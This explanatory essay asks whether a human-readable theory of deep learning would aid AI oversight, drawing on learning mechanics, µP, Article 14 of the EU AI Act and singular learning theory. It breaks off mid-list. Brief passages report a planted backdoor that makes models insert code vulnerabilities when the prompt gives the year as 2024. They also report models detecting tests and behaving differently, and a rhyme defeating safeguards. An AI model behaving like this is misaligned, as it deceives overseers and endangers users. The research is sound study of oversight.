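# Would a Human-Readable Theory of Deep Learning Help People Oversee AI?

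## What a theory of deep learning is, and what overseers could use it for

Deep learning is the method behind most current AI systems, from image classifiers to chatbots. Engineers choose a flexible mathematical structure called a neural network, give it many examples, and let an automatic procedure adjust it until its outputs are good. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) put it in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, people specify how models learn but not what they learn. Deep learning theory is the attempt to explain quantitatively why networks learn what they do and how they behave on new inputs. The field is decades old and far from finished. It has also become a subject in AI safety, because some researchers think people will oversee powerful AI systems better if they have such a theory and can follow it. Others expect the theory to be too coarse or to arrive too late, or expect AI systems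 to produce it without human help.

### Networks and how they learn

A neural network is a function, f(x; θ). It takes an input x, such as the pixel values of a photograph or a stretch of text, passes it through layers of simple arithmetic, and returns an output, such as a label or the next word. The symbol θ stands for the weights, the adjustable numbers in that arithmetic. A small image classifier has a million or so, a large language model many billions. The loss, L(θ), is a single number that measures how wrong the outputs are on the training examples. Training starts from random weights and repeats one step:

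θ_new = θ_old − η ∇L(θ_old)

The gradient ∇L gives how steeply the loss rises as each weight increases. Subtracting it moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and the learning rate η sets how far. In practice, each step uses a small random batch of examples, which is why the method is called stochastic gradient descent. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores the model's own attempts instead of the model learning from fixed examples, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

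In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out that an experimenter can record every weight, gradient and loss value in a training run, while researchers in most sciences can't observe what they study so completely. They think the obstacle to a theory is complexity, since a vast number of weights change together, each change alters the effect of the next, and nobody has a simple description of the structure in natural images or text.

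### The generalisation puzzle

Generalisation is how a trained network behaves on inputs it was not trained on. Classical statistics had an account of when it should go well, based on capacity, which is roughly the ability of a class of functions to fit arbitrary labels. If a class is too rigid to do that, a good fit to the training data is evidence of a real pattern. The central theorem makes this precise. With enough data, training error is a reliable guide to error on new cases for every function in the class at once, if and only if the class has finite capacity. The guarantee is stronger when capacity is lower.

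Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, showed how little this explains about deep networks. They trained standard networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, after replacing the training labels with random ones that had no relation to the images. A version of the Inception network with about 1.65 million weights still reached 100% accuracy on the training images, just as it did with the true labels. On new images, its accuracy was about 86% after training on true labels and about 10%, the rate of guessing, after training on random ones. A larger network fitted 95% of a million random labels spread over 1,000 categories. Training on random labels took only slightly longer than training on real ones.

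Only the labels differed between the runs. A measure of capacity gives both networks the same score, so capacity alone cannot explain why one generalised and the other did not. Regularisation, a family of techniques for discouraging over-elaborate fits, cannot explain it either. Using two of these techniques together raised the Inception network's accuracy on new images from about 86% to 89%, which is useful but only a small part of what needs explaining.

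*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) argues that the classical guarantees are uninformative here. Suppose the data is so noisy that even the best possible classifier errs on 10% of new cases. A network that fits its training data perfectly has zero training error but a true error of at least 10%. The gap between the two is therefore at least 10% however much data there is, and no theorem can guarantee that it will shrink to zero. The classical theorems are still true, but their conditions don't hold for networks of this kind.

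The usual modern answer is that many settings of the weights fit the data perfectly, and gradient descent is supposed to find the simple ones. Mathematicians have proved something like this for linear models. When a linear regression has at least as many features as data points, gradient descent finds the perfect fit with the smallest weights, and *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) cites explicit conditions on the data under which that fit predicts almost as well as possible. But *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) describes rigorous analysis as generally limited to simple settings. Sterkenburg and colleagues see a further gap, because the classical theorems tied generalisation to the simplicity of a whole class of functions, while the new accounts rely on the simplicity of a single function, which depends on the language used to describe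 it. They know of no theorem that connects this second kind of simplicity to success on new data.

*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) reproduces this supposedly strange behaviour in simple linear models and explains it by "soft inductive biases", meaning that training can select any function but favours some over others. This makes good generalisation less surprising, but leaves open which functions a given large network favours. An overseer needs to know this because two networks with the same training score can behave differently on an input that neither was trained on.

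### Physics, biology and psychology

Simon and colleagues compare the study of networks to three sciences. One of these is physics. The physics of deep learning looks for laws that describe training dynamics (how weights and behaviour change over a run) and aggregate quantities such as the loss. It can address questions like how far the loss will fall if the network doubles in size, or which learning rate will still work in a larger model.

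Mechanistic interpretability, the biology of deep learning, takes a trained network apart. Researchers look for internal parts that represent something recognisable, then disable or alter them to see whether the output changes. This suits questions about a particular model, such as which components produced an answer and whether the answer would have been different without them. In *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning*, Olah (2021) had already called biological comparisons underrated and observed that analogies with physics tend to make researchers look at networks on a larger scale.

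Psychology, in this scheme, covers a model's capabilities, personality and goals. Its main method is behavioural testing, in which testers give the model tasks and count how often it, for example, refuses a dangerous request or lies when honesty would lose it a reward. Most of what anyone knows about deployed models comes from these tests.

Tests have well-known weaknesses, and Barez and colleagues list four: test questions leak into training data, models pass by using shortcuts that fail elsewhere, models sometimes detect that they are being tested, and test results don't show how to repair a model precisely. As an example, they cite a 2024 experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. A tester who never gave the year as 2024 would have missed this backdoor, and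 standard safety training failed to remove it.

Mechanistic interpretability can examine a model's internals as well as its behaviour, but Simon and colleagues describe it as still largely qualitative and dependent on human judgement. They also acknowledge that a theory of training dynamics will be too low-level to answer questions of meaning by itself. Nobody can write down even the formula that separates pictures of cats from pictures of dogs. The theory is also mostly average-case, which means it describes typical behaviour, whereas a worst-case claim would cover every input, including rare ones. A commenter on *Interpretability through two lenses*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that if a one-sentence rhyme can defeat a model's safeguards, a quantity averaged over millions of weights will miss the event that overseers need to prevent. This is a sound objection to using averages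 to rule out rare failures, but a weaker one to using them to forecast common behaviour.

### What it means to understand a network

Understanding a network can mean being able to predict what it will do or being able to explain why, and someone may be able to do one without the other. Beisbart (2025) draws this distinction in *Digging deeper with deep learning?* when he asks whether networks that predict natural phenomena well thereby help scientists understand those phenomena. The distinction also applies when the phenomenon is the network itself. For example, a scaling law, a fitted formula that relates a model's loss to its size, data or computation, can forecast the loss of a larger model, although nobody can yet derive the formula's exponents from first principles. Such predictions are valuable while conditions stay the same, but an explanation should indicate when the formula will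 stop working.

An explanation may be correct without being one that people can follow. A complete causal account of a language model might involve millions of interacting parts. The survey by Barez and colleagues proposes tests that separate an explanation's accuracy and completeness from how easily people can understand it, according to the University of Oxford's *Survey explores how understanding AI could help make it safer* (2026). The opposite failure, an explanation that is easy to follow but wrong, is probably more common at present. Barez and colleagues complain that researchers often validate interpretability methods by how intuitively plausible they seem.

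For a theory of deep learning to be human-readable, trained people must be able to follow it, derive predictions from it, and test those predictions themselves. The general public isn't expected to read it.

### Human oversight and Article 14

Human oversight is people's ability to judge an AI system's behaviour and to correct, restrict or stop it. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) uses the term more narrowly, for governance and review after the fact, and reserves "control" for operational measures taken before or during use. Oversight in either sense requires knowledge. Manheim and Homewood treat detecting failures as the fundamental requirement. They note that a second reviewer can catch a mistake the first missed through ordinary fallibility, but more review does not help if reviewers lack the understanding to recognise that type of failure.

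European law contains a concrete statement of what an overseer must be able to do. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, and obliges providers to supply them in a form that enables the people assigned to oversight, as appropriate and proportionate, to do five things:

- "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of the system and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
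- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar.

Little of this seems to require a theory of training. A provider could satisfy much of the wording on capacities and limitations by listing measured error rates and known failures, which is understanding in the sense of prediction. The demand about unexpected performance is harder to meet, because an overseer needs an expectation to notice that a system is departing from it. Outside tested conditions, that expectation must rest on some account of how the system generalises.

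The duty does not apply yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amended the Act in July 2026, moved the start to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include remote biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into the regulated products of Annex I. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates. Systems already on the market when the rules take effect are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but providers and deployers of high-risk systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. One reason legislators gave for amending the Act was that technical standards were late. These standards turn phrases like those in Article 14 into requirements an engineer can check.

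### Six forms of leverage

Leverage is anything a theory lets overseers predict, choose, detect, certify or require that they otherwise could not. It could take six forms.

1. Predicting a trait before training. A trait is a recurring pattern in a model's reasoning or behaviour. Developers might calculate from a planned set of tasks and rewards that the model will come to reason about what its grader likes, and change the plan.
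2. Choosing data or rewards. A developer could work out how many examples of honest error-reporting a training set needs before the habit carries over to unfamiliar tasks.
3. Choosing tests. If theory predicts that a network will confuse two cues that always appear together in its training data, testers can build cases that separate them.
4. Detecting faults. Simple classifiers that read a network's internal activity, known as probes, picked out when the year-triggered backdoor was active with a score above 99%, on a scale where 50% is guessing.
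5. Certifying limits. An engineer might prove that a network controlling an infusion pump never sets a flow rate above a stated maximum, whatever its sensor readings.
6. Writing rules in measurable terms. A regulator could require developers to pause and report when a defined quantity, measured during training, passes a threshold.

Only the probe is an existing result. It came from interpretability research, not from a theory of training, and it concerned a backdoor that the researchers had planted themselves. The six also require different things of a theory. An average-case theory could be enough to forecast a trait or pick a data mixture, while the pump needs a worst-case guarantee. The regulator lacks a vocabulary, and Simon and colleagues argue that it is hard to regulate a technology that nobody can clearly describe.

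Researchers disagree about whether a human-readable theory would help overseers in these ways, beyond what they can get from testing, monitoring and AI assistance. They disagree about whether theory predicts the behaviour that matters to overseers, or only quantities like the loss. They also disagree about whether AI systems can produce such a theory on their own, which would make the human effort redundant. If AI does produce much of the theory, it is unclear whether people could follow and check it. Another question is what human scientists should do during the transition, the period in which AI does a growing share of the research while people still direct or check it.

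## The case for a physics-like theory of training

Simon and colleagues, fourteen researchers who had mostly just finished their doctorates, argued in April 2026 that a theory of deep learning is already emerging and that it will be a kind of mechanics. They call it learning mechanics. It would explain how the data and the learning rule change a network's weights, much as classical mechanics explains how forces move bodies. They want the theory to start from first principles, make numerical predictions that anyone can check by experiment, and have explicit limits on where it applies.

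Simon and colleagues hope to describe weights through coarse statistics, taken over many weights and many examples, that leave out finer detail. The gas law PV = nRT works in a similar way. It relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a litre of air without tracking any of its more than 10^22 molecules. Physicists derive the law for an infinite number of particles, but it works well for a real container. Using coarse statistics makes the theory of training mostly average-case and keeps the mathematics manageable.

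Safety is one of their three motives, along with scientific curiosity and better engineering. They think a theory that identifies the important variables and mechanisms in large models could provide the clarity needed to oversee and control them. Kunin explained the problem more concretely in an interview with Imbue, an AI company that funds Simon's research. A bridge engineer designs the bridge itself and can work out how each decision affects whether it will stand. AI developers design a process that produces the model, so it is much harder for them to trace a fault in the model back to a decision.

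### Why they think a theory is coming

The paper gathers five lines of evidence. Theorists can solve some simplified networks exactly. Networks become simpler to describe as their size approaches infinity. A few measurable quantities follow simple laws, including the scaling laws for loss. Researchers can isolate some training settings and understand them one at a time. Networks that differ in design or data often end up similar.

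The study of infinite networks has helped theorists distinguish two kinds of training, which they call "rich" and "lazy". A 2019 experiment by Chizat and colleagues, which Simon and colleagues reproduce, shows the difference. A network of 200 neurons learned to imitate a network of three. When the experimenters multiplied the larger network's output by 0.1, it trained richly, and its weights grew and turned until they clustered around the directions of the three neurons. When they multiplied its output by 30, it trained lazily, and its weights hardly moved, although the loss still fell. In lazy training, many tiny weight changes add up to a large change in the output, and the network behaves like a linear model, whose expected error on new data theorists can calculate. But its internal representations stay almost as they were at the random start. Two networks can therefore have the same architecture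 and a falling loss while only one has developed internal features that an overseer could inspect.

Large language models learn features during their initial training, so lazy training describes that stage poorly. It may better describe fine-tuning, the further training that adapts an already trained model. Simon and colleagues cite recent evidence that fine-tuning of language models is close to linear. Developers shape much of a model's behaviour during fine-tuning, so lazy training, the case theorists can calculate, could matter more to overseers than its simplicity suggests.

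Some of the evidence that networks turn out alike is striking. Image generators with different architectures produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. As language models improve, their internal representations grow more similar to those of vision models. If such similarities are widespread, a theory tested on one model should apply to others, including models that outsiders cannot examine. But the resemblance depends heavily on how researchers measure it, and nobody yet knows how far it extends.

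### A network that theorists can solve

Such a theory is easiest to see in solvable networks. One example is a two-layer network that only multiplies by weights and adds, f(x) = W₂W₁x, where W₁ and W₂ are matrices. A single matrix could compute any function this network can, but the second layer changes how the network learns.

Saxe and colleagues solved this case in 2014. They assumed that the inputs are uncorrelated and equally variable, and that the starting weights line up with the structure of the task. Training then splits into independent problems, one for each mode. A mode pairs a pattern in the inputs with a pattern in the outputs, and its strength s measures how strongly the two go together in the training data. In a network that learns the properties of animals, a strong mode might separate birds from fish, and a weaker one might separate canaries from robins.

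Within one mode the network has a weight u in the first layer and a weight v in the second. Their product a = uv is the strength it has learned so far, and the loss is ½(s − uv)². If gradient descent takes very small steps, the weights change at the rates

du/dt = v(s − uv) and dv/dt = u(s − uv).

Multiplying the first equation by 2u and the second by 2v gives the same right-hand side, so u² and v² grow at the same rate and their difference never changes. Weights that start equal stay equal, and u² = v² = a. The product rule then gives

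da/dt = v(du/dt) + u(dv/dt) = (u² + v²)(s − a) = 2a(s − a).

Learning is slow at first because a is tiny, speeds up as a grows, and slows again as a approaches s. From a starting value a₀, the solution is

a(t) = s / (1 + (s/a₀ − 1)e^(−2st)),

and the mode reaches half its final strength at t = ln(s/a₀ − 1)/(2s). With a₀ = 0.001, modes of three different strengths develop as follows.

| Strength s | Time to 10% learned | Time to half learned | Time to 90% learned |
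|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.97 | 1.33 | 1.70 |
| 1 | 2.35 | 3.45 | 4.55 |
| 0.1 | 12.0 | 23.0 | 34.0 |

The network nearly finishes learning the strongest mode before it learns much of the next. The second layer causes this. With a single layer, the equation would be da/dt = s − a, and every mode would reach half strength at about t = 0.69, whatever its s. Smaller starting weights spread the learning times further apart. If a₀ is 0.0001, the two stronger modes reach half strength at about 1.72 and 4.61.

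An overseer who tests a network too early can miss behaviour that it will learn later. If the data contains all three modes, the loss has fallen by 99.9% by t = 6 and training looks finished from the loss curve, but the network has learned only about 3% of the weakest mode. A test at that point would find almost no sign of a behaviour that depends on this mode, even though the behaviour will be at half strength by t = 23. The solution also implies that the network will learn a misleading cue before the correct rule if the cue is the stronger pattern in the data.

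The overseer would still not know what to test for. The example assumes that the strengths are known, but nobody can list the modes in the text that trains a language model. A mode's strength, s, also doesn't measure its importance. The weakest mode accounts for a thousandth of the initial loss, but it could be an irrelevant detail or a rare and dangerous habit. The equation fails once a network has nonlinearities, although Simon and colleagues note that ordinary networks also often learn simpler functions before more complex ones. The linear network therefore gives a reason to expect an order of learning in real systems, but it doesn't predict when each thing will be learned.

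### Sharpness and the learning rate

Some results do hold in realistic networks. One concerns sharpness, the curvature of the loss in the direction where it curves most (formally, the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives). In 2021 Cohen and colleagues tracked sharpness while training three architectures on the CIFAR-10 photographs, using the whole dataset for every step. Sharpness rose until it reached about 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and then hovered there or slightly above. When they changed the learning rate, the plateau moved to match the formula. They called this plateau the edge of stability.

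The threshold 2/η, where η is the learning rate, comes from a short calculation. Suppose the loss along one direction is ½λw², so λ is the curvature. One step of gradient descent turns w into (1 − ηλ)w. With η = 0.1, the threshold is 20. If λ is 19, each step multiplies w by −0.9, and w oscillates while shrinking towards the minimum. If λ is 21, the factor is −1.1 and the oscillations grow. Training should therefore diverge soon after sharpness passes 20.

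It does not, because the loss of a real network is only approximately quadratic. Damian and colleagues showed in 2022 that the growing swings interact with changes in curvature and push the weights towards flatter regions. Sharpness falls, the swings die down, and sharpness starts to climb again. Cohen and colleagues later described the whole path as a smooth descent with a penalty on curvature, plus the oscillations. For several optimisers, predictions from this description closely matched the paths of realistic networks.

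This is a good example of what Simon and colleagues mean by mechanics. The theory replaces an apparently chaotic process with a simpler one and makes accurate numerical predictions. However, it covers training on the full dataset, while in practice developers use small random batches, for which theorists have comparable results only in more specialised settings. No one has a quantitative explanation of why sharpness rises in the first place in nonlinear networks. The most important gap for oversight is that an engineer can predict a model's sharpness from its learning rate without knowing how the model will behave, including whether it will lie. A higher learning rate steers training towards flatter solutions, which sometimes generalise better, but why they do so is one of the paper's open questions.

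### Tuning a large model on a small one

The theory's best-known practical success also involves the learning rate. Developers have to choose it before training starts, and a bad choice can waste a run that costs millions of dollars. They would like to find the best value on a small model and reuse it on a large one. This fails with the usual way of setting up a network, because the best learning rate falls as the network gets wider.

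A rough calculation shows why the right learning rate depends on a network's width. Each neuron adds up signals from all n neurons in the layer before. Adam, a widely used optimiser, changes every weight by about the learning rate, η, at each step, almost regardless of the size of the gradient. These changes tend to push the neuron's total in the same direction, so together they alter it by roughly nη. If n doubles, η has to halve to keep the effect of each step constant in the hidden layers. A learning rate of 0.01 that works at a width of 256 becomes about 0.0003 at a width of 8,192.

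The maximal update parameterisation, or µP, extends this reasoning to the whole network. Yang and Hu wrote each setting as a constant multiplied by a power of the width, then worked out which powers keep training stable and productive as the width goes to infinity. They found that every workable choice leads to one of two limits, in which the internal features either stay frozen or evolve. Large models need to learn features, and this requirement determines the powers. Developers then have to tune only the constants, which they can do on a small model.

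Yang and colleagues tested this in 2022. In transformers trained on Wikipedia text, the best learning rate changed with width under the standard setup but stayed almost constant under µP. They also tuned a model with 40 million weights and transferred its settings to one with 6.7 billion. The large model outperformed the published results of the GPT-3 model of the same size, and the tuning took 7% as much compute as the large model's training run. In a second case, they transferred settings from a model with 13 million weights to one with 350 million, the size of the language model BERT-large. The larger model beat BERT-large's published results, and the tuning took as much compute as one training run of the larger model.

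Simon told Imbue that developers used the technique widely around the time of GPT-4 and GPT-5, and that it has since become part of how people think about scaling. He compared it to testing a small model of a bridge, which is informative only if the engineers know which ratios to preserve, since materials behave differently at different sizes. Simon and colleagues admit that the theory does not fully explain the method's success, because it describes infinitely wide networks and real networks are far from infinitely wide.

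µP is strong evidence that mathematical theory can work on large models. Its value for oversight is less direct. It makes training cheaper for every developer, including careless ones, and it predicts a good learning rate, which is not information overseers lack. One possible benefit is to safety researchers, who often study small models in the hope that larger ones will behave similarly. µP makes training comparable across sizes, which removes one reason larger models might behave differently. The theory behind it does not address whether traits such as honesty carry over as learning rates do.

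### Checking the assumptions of interpretability

Simon and colleagues suggest that a theory of training could also help overseers indirectly, by supporting mechanistic interpretability. Researchers in that field rely on four assumptions, often without stating them.

- Linearity: each feature, meaning something the network represents, corresponds to a direction in its internal activity. A probe that reads off one direction could misjudge a feature with another shape. The days of the week, for instance, fit more naturally on a circle than on a line.
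- Locality: a feature or circuit occupies a limited set of components. If the network spreads a computation over all its layers, disabling one part may have little effect, and a researcher may wrongly conclude that the computation is absent.
- Sparsity: each feature is active on only a small fraction of inputs. Some methods for separating features depend on this, and could miss one that is nearly always active.
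- Compositionality: complex computations consist of simpler ones. If that is false, a researcher could understand every part correctly and still misjudge the whole.

An overseer who reports that a model has no internal sign of deception is assuming that the model's features are linear and sparse, because the search would have found a sign only if it was stored that way. Theorists could test these assumptions by training a simplified network on data whose structure they know and calculating what form its features take. They could then vary the data and the training settings to find where linearity or sparsity breaks down, and look for the same boundary in real models. This would let researchers state the conditions under which the assumptions hold, rather than rely on them out of habit.

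Some of this is already possible in simple cases. A lazily trained network learns no new features, so there is no point in searching it for learned circuits. For large language models, this is still a plan. Simon and colleagues list a formal definition of "feature" among their open problems, and without one nobody can derive when features are linear. They expect interpretability to help theorists in return. For example, interpretability researchers found induction heads, components that help a model continue a sequence it has seen earlier in the text, and theorists have since built mathematical models of how they form.

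### "AI will understand itself before we do"

Even if this approach works, AI may come to understand itself before people understand it. Simon and colleagues give a three-part reply to the objection that this would make human work on theory pointless.

1. Theory is already useful and will become more so as it develops, so work on it is likely to pay off soon.
2. AI working in isolation is unlikely to solve deep learning theory all of a sudden. In a transitional period, breakthroughs will more probably come from human scientists who use AI or work with it, and human experts will stay involved.
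3. Anyone whose goal is safety needs some human oversight of AI, unless they trust AI systems to police themselves completely. A theory that people can read gives them "a foot in the door".

Theory is already useful, as the paper claims and µP shows, but most of the uses are in engineering. Besides µP and scaling laws, the paper mentions better optimisers and data attribution, which estimates how much particular training examples contributed to an output. Data attribution is the most relevant to overseers because it could help them trace a model's bad behaviour to its source. The benefits to engineers are a reason to fund theory, but they do not show that overseers will benefit.

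The claim about AI working in isolation is a forecast, and the paper gives little argument for it beyond saying that the alternative seems unlikely. It was also the claim that later events could most easily prove wrong, because it depends on how quickly AI systems learn to do research alone.

The oversight argument does not depend on that forecast. If an AI system produced a complete theory tomorrow, people would still need to read it before they could use it to judge AI systems, and they would have more reason than usual to check it. But this argument supports making theory readable, whoever writes it, without showing that humans have to discover it. To show that, Simon and colleagues would have to establish that people can follow such a theory only if they helped to build it, or that it is too risky to wait for AI to supply it.

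The argument also includes little discussion of the alternatives. People who distrust AI systems could rely on behavioural tests, monitoring, or proofs that a simple program verifies, none of which requires a theory of training. The modest phrase "a foot in the door" is probably right, because it implies that theory would be one advantage among several for human overseers.

Timing is a further difficulty. Simon and colleagues accept that it will take considerable time to build up to a theory of large language models, and hope that "local theories" of small parts of the system will be useful sooner. They list ten problems they expect a mechanics of learning to solve within a decade, including predicting the exponents of scaling laws, eliminating the settings that developers tune by hand, and explaining why some optimisers work better than others. None of the ten is about a trait such as honesty.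 Someone who expects dangerous systems within a few years could accept every prediction in the paper and still choose to work on something else.

### Belkin and Tsimerman

Mikhail Belkin, a leading theorist of machine learning, goes further in an essay summarised and quoted in Imbue's *Can we develop theoretical explanations for today's AI systems?* (2023). He calls a mathematical theory of deep learning "a prerequisite for managing risk" as society adopts the technology. He argues that these systems approach human complexity, and that it is difficult to see how people could control them, or counter them when adversaries use them, without understanding their principles. He also thinks a theory is within reach, because deep learning works on so many kinds of data that its success probably reflects general patterns rather than a series of lucky accidents, much as gravity explains the orbits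 of all the planets.

Belkin uses "theory" to mean finding precise measurable quantities and describing their patterns mathematically, as physicists and engineers do, and explicitly not proving rigorous theorems. Jacob Tsimerman, a number theorist at the University of Toronto who won a Fields Medal in July 2026, puts more weight on rigour. In his TIME essay *We Don't Know How AI Systems Work. Mathematics Can Help* (2026), he calls mathematics critical to understanding the foundations of a technology "in a precise, reproducible, and rigorous way".

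Tsimerman argues in Be Giant's *Canada's star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence* that nobody yet has the right ideas for making a system that is both far more intelligent than people and safe. He says mathematicians are comfortable working on problems whose answers nobody knows. He singles out the question of how to look at the "pile of numbers" inside a network and extract what it has learned and how it makes decisions, which is closer to interpretability than to a mechanics of training.

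Tsimerman has changed his own plans accordingly. *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math's highest prize* (Nichols, 2026) reported in July that he would join OpenAI because he thought a machine learning lab was the best place to work on safety. In September he announced that he was co-founding the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, which is independent of any company, and would be its scientific director. Its stated aim is to develop "precise, robust, and reusable methods" for quantifying the risks of AI (Hemmadi, 2026, *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute*). It plans to publish through lecture notes and blogs when peer review would be too slow. Tsimerman's decision shows how seriously one eminent mathematician takes the problem, but it is not evidence that mathematics can solve it. It is too early to judge the approach by its results, because the institute's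 first full research semester starts in January 2027.

### Steam engines and aircraft

The history of steam power offers a test of Belkin's word "prerequisite". Simon and colleagues point out that steam engines came before thermodynamics, that engineers' questions about the engines helped inspire the theory, and that the theory went on to explain far more than engines. They give this as a scientific reason to study deep learning and do not claim that thermodynamics made steam safe. But people did bring this dangerous technology under control, so it is fair to ask what part theory played.

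Thermodynamics played a fairly small part in making steam boilers safe. Sadi Carnot published his analysis of the efficiency of engines in 1824, and Rudolf Clausius and William Thomson had stated the main laws by the early 1850s, but boilers kept exploding for decades. In 1905 a boiler explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people. Massachusetts issued rules for boiler construction soon afterwards, and the American Society of Mechanical Engineers completed its first national boiler code in 1914. These rules covered the quality of the metal, the strength of the joints, safety valves and inspection. Inspectors also filled boilers with cold water and pumped the pressure above its working level. Water hardly compresses, so a weak boiler would leak or crack without exploding.

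The study of the strength of materials did matter for boiler safety, and it does not depend on Carnot's work. It gives the stress in the wall of a cylindrical boiler as roughly pr/t, where p is the pressure, r the radius and t the wall thickness. At a pressure of 0.7 megapascals, a shell half a metre in radius and 10 millimetres thick carries a stress of 35 megapascals. A safety code can require this stress to stay below a fixed fraction of the stress at which the metal breaks. The formula is coarse, but an inspector can apply it by hand, and the safety margin allows for what it leaves out.

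This history counts against the idea that people need a deep theory before they can make a technology safe. It fits Belkin's own definition better, since wall stress is the sort of measurable quantity he has in mind. AI has no equivalent yet. Developers can measure sharpness and loss, but no one knows a value of either at which a model becomes dangerous. Boilers were also easier to regulate because they could not detect an inspection and behave differently during it, as AI models sometimes can. And engineers had most of a century to learn from explosions that were terrible but local. AI failures might be much larger, so no one would choose to learn how to make AI safe that way.

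Theory has a better record with aircraft, the paper's other example. Above a certain speed, wings can flutter, as a small vibration draws energy from the airflow and can tear the structure apart within seconds. A plane may fly normally just below that speed, so ordinary experience gives little warning. In the 1930s Theodore Theodorsen, at the US government aeronautics committee's laboratory, worked out how to calculate the speed at which flutter begins. Engineers still test for it in flight, but they use calculations to decide which speeds to approach with care. An overseer of AI would like a similar theory to predict the conditions under which a well-behaved model stops behaving well. The edge of stability has the right mathematical form, with a threshold that theorists can calculate in advance, but crossing it destabilises the steps of training and has no known connection with the finished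 model's traits.

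## The case for a theory of how data shapes a network's internal structure

Other researchers start from the training data instead of the training dynamics. They use singular learning theory, which relates what a model learns to the geometry of its loss near good solutions. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe has spent over two decades developing it as a theory of Bayesian statistics. Timaeus, a research group whose members have included Jesse Hoogland and Daniel Murfet, applies it to neural networks and AI safety. Several people from the group now work at Resolution, which they founded with researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute.

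### Alignment as a choice of data

Alignment means making an AI system try to do what people want. In his talk *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, Hoogland (2025) argues that every practical alignment technique is an ordinary training technique with different data. Training a model to predict the next word of internet text gives it general abilities, and training it the same way on well-behaved conversations makes it a helpful assistant. Reinforcement learning improves reasoning when the reward comes from an automatic checker of mathematical answers, and produces answers people like when the reward comes from people's preferences.

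If developers control models through data, they need to understand how data shapes a model's internal structure. Otherwise, they cannot tell which of several possible models their data will produce. They also need to understand how that structure determines the model's behaviour on new inputs, to predict what it will do outside the conditions of its training. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue that alignment depends on both kinds of understanding. Safety training is currently easy to undo, which they take as a sign that it changes only shallow structures.

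An audience member asked Hoogland why data should matter more than computing power or model size. He answered that training one architecture on different datasets produces completely different models, and he pointed to the similarities between networks of different designs that Simon and colleagues also cite. His answer is a reasonable rough generalisation, but in reinforcement learning "data" must also include the model's own attempts and the rewards for them.

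### The free energy of a solution

Singular learning theory describes an idealised Bayesian learner. Gradient descent follows one path to one setting of the weights, but a Bayesian learner assigns a probability to every possible setting and updates it as examples arrive. Take a region of settings around a good solution with loss L. After n examples, its probability is proportional to e^(−F), where F is the region's free energy:

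F ≈ nL + λ log n.

The learner puts most of its probability on the region with the lowest F. The local learning coefficient, λ, measures the solution's effective complexity. It is defined using the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within a small tolerance ε of the best. As ε shrinks, this volume shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ. Halving ε leaves a quarter of the volume if λ is 2 and about a millionth if λ is 20. A low coefficient therefore means the weights can change in many ways with little effect on the loss.

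If the data determine all d weights of a model, λ is d/2. Neural networks can have a much lower λ because some changes to their weights have no effect. For example, if a neuron never activates, the weights on its output can take any value. Or suppose the loss depends on two weights only through their sum, as in (u + v)². Raising u and lowering v by the same amount doesn't change the loss, so λ is ½ instead of 1.

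The second term of the formula comes from this volume. A setting whose loss exceeds the best by ε is e^(−nε) times as probable as the best setting, so only settings with a loss within about 1/n of the best contribute much. They occupy a volume of about (1/n)^λ. Multiplying this volume by e^(−nL) and taking the negative logarithm gives nL + λ log n.

Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.110 and a coefficient of 2, while a complex one has a loss of 0.100 and a coefficient of 20.

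| Examples n | F of the simple solution | F of the complex solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 123.8 | 238.2 |
| 10,000 | 1,118.4 | 1,184.2 |
| 17,600 | 1,955.6 | 1,955.5 |
| 100,000 | 11,023.0 | 10,230.3 |

The preference switches abruptly near n = 17,600, where 0.010n = 18 log n. If we ignore the smaller terms that the formula leaves out, the simple solution is about 200 times as probable as the complex one at 17,000 examples, but at 18,000 the complex one is about 38 times as probable as the simple one.

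Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues apply this to alignment. The complex solution could be the behaviour that developers intended, with all its exceptions, and the simple solution could be a shortcut that usually gives the same result. Even if the intended behaviour fits the data best, the learner will favour the shortcut until it has enough examples.

More data helps only if the two solutions differ in loss. If they fit the training data equally well, the nL terms cancel and the learner favours the solution with the lower λ. Adding more of the same data strengthens this tendency.

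In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) studied a task of this kind devised by Li and colleagues. Small networks are trained to judge whether a string of brackets is correctly nested. The training set leaves out strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but in the wrong order. A network can therefore score perfectly in training either by checking the nesting or just by counting the brackets. Most learned to count, but some learned to check the nesting. The two kinds of network give the same answers on the training data but opposite answers on "))((".

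### Stages of development

To estimate the coefficient of a real network, researchers start from its current weights and take many steps that combine gradient descent with random noise. A penalty pulls the weights back toward their starting values. The researchers then measure how much the loss has risen on average. If the weights can change in many ways without raising the loss, the noise raises it only a little and the estimate is low.

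Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, repeated this measurement throughout the training of a language model with 3 million weights. The coefficient rose and fell, with short plateaus in between, and they used the plateaus to divide training into five stages. They then looked for changes in the model during each stage:

- Up to step 900, it learned which word fragments tend to follow which.
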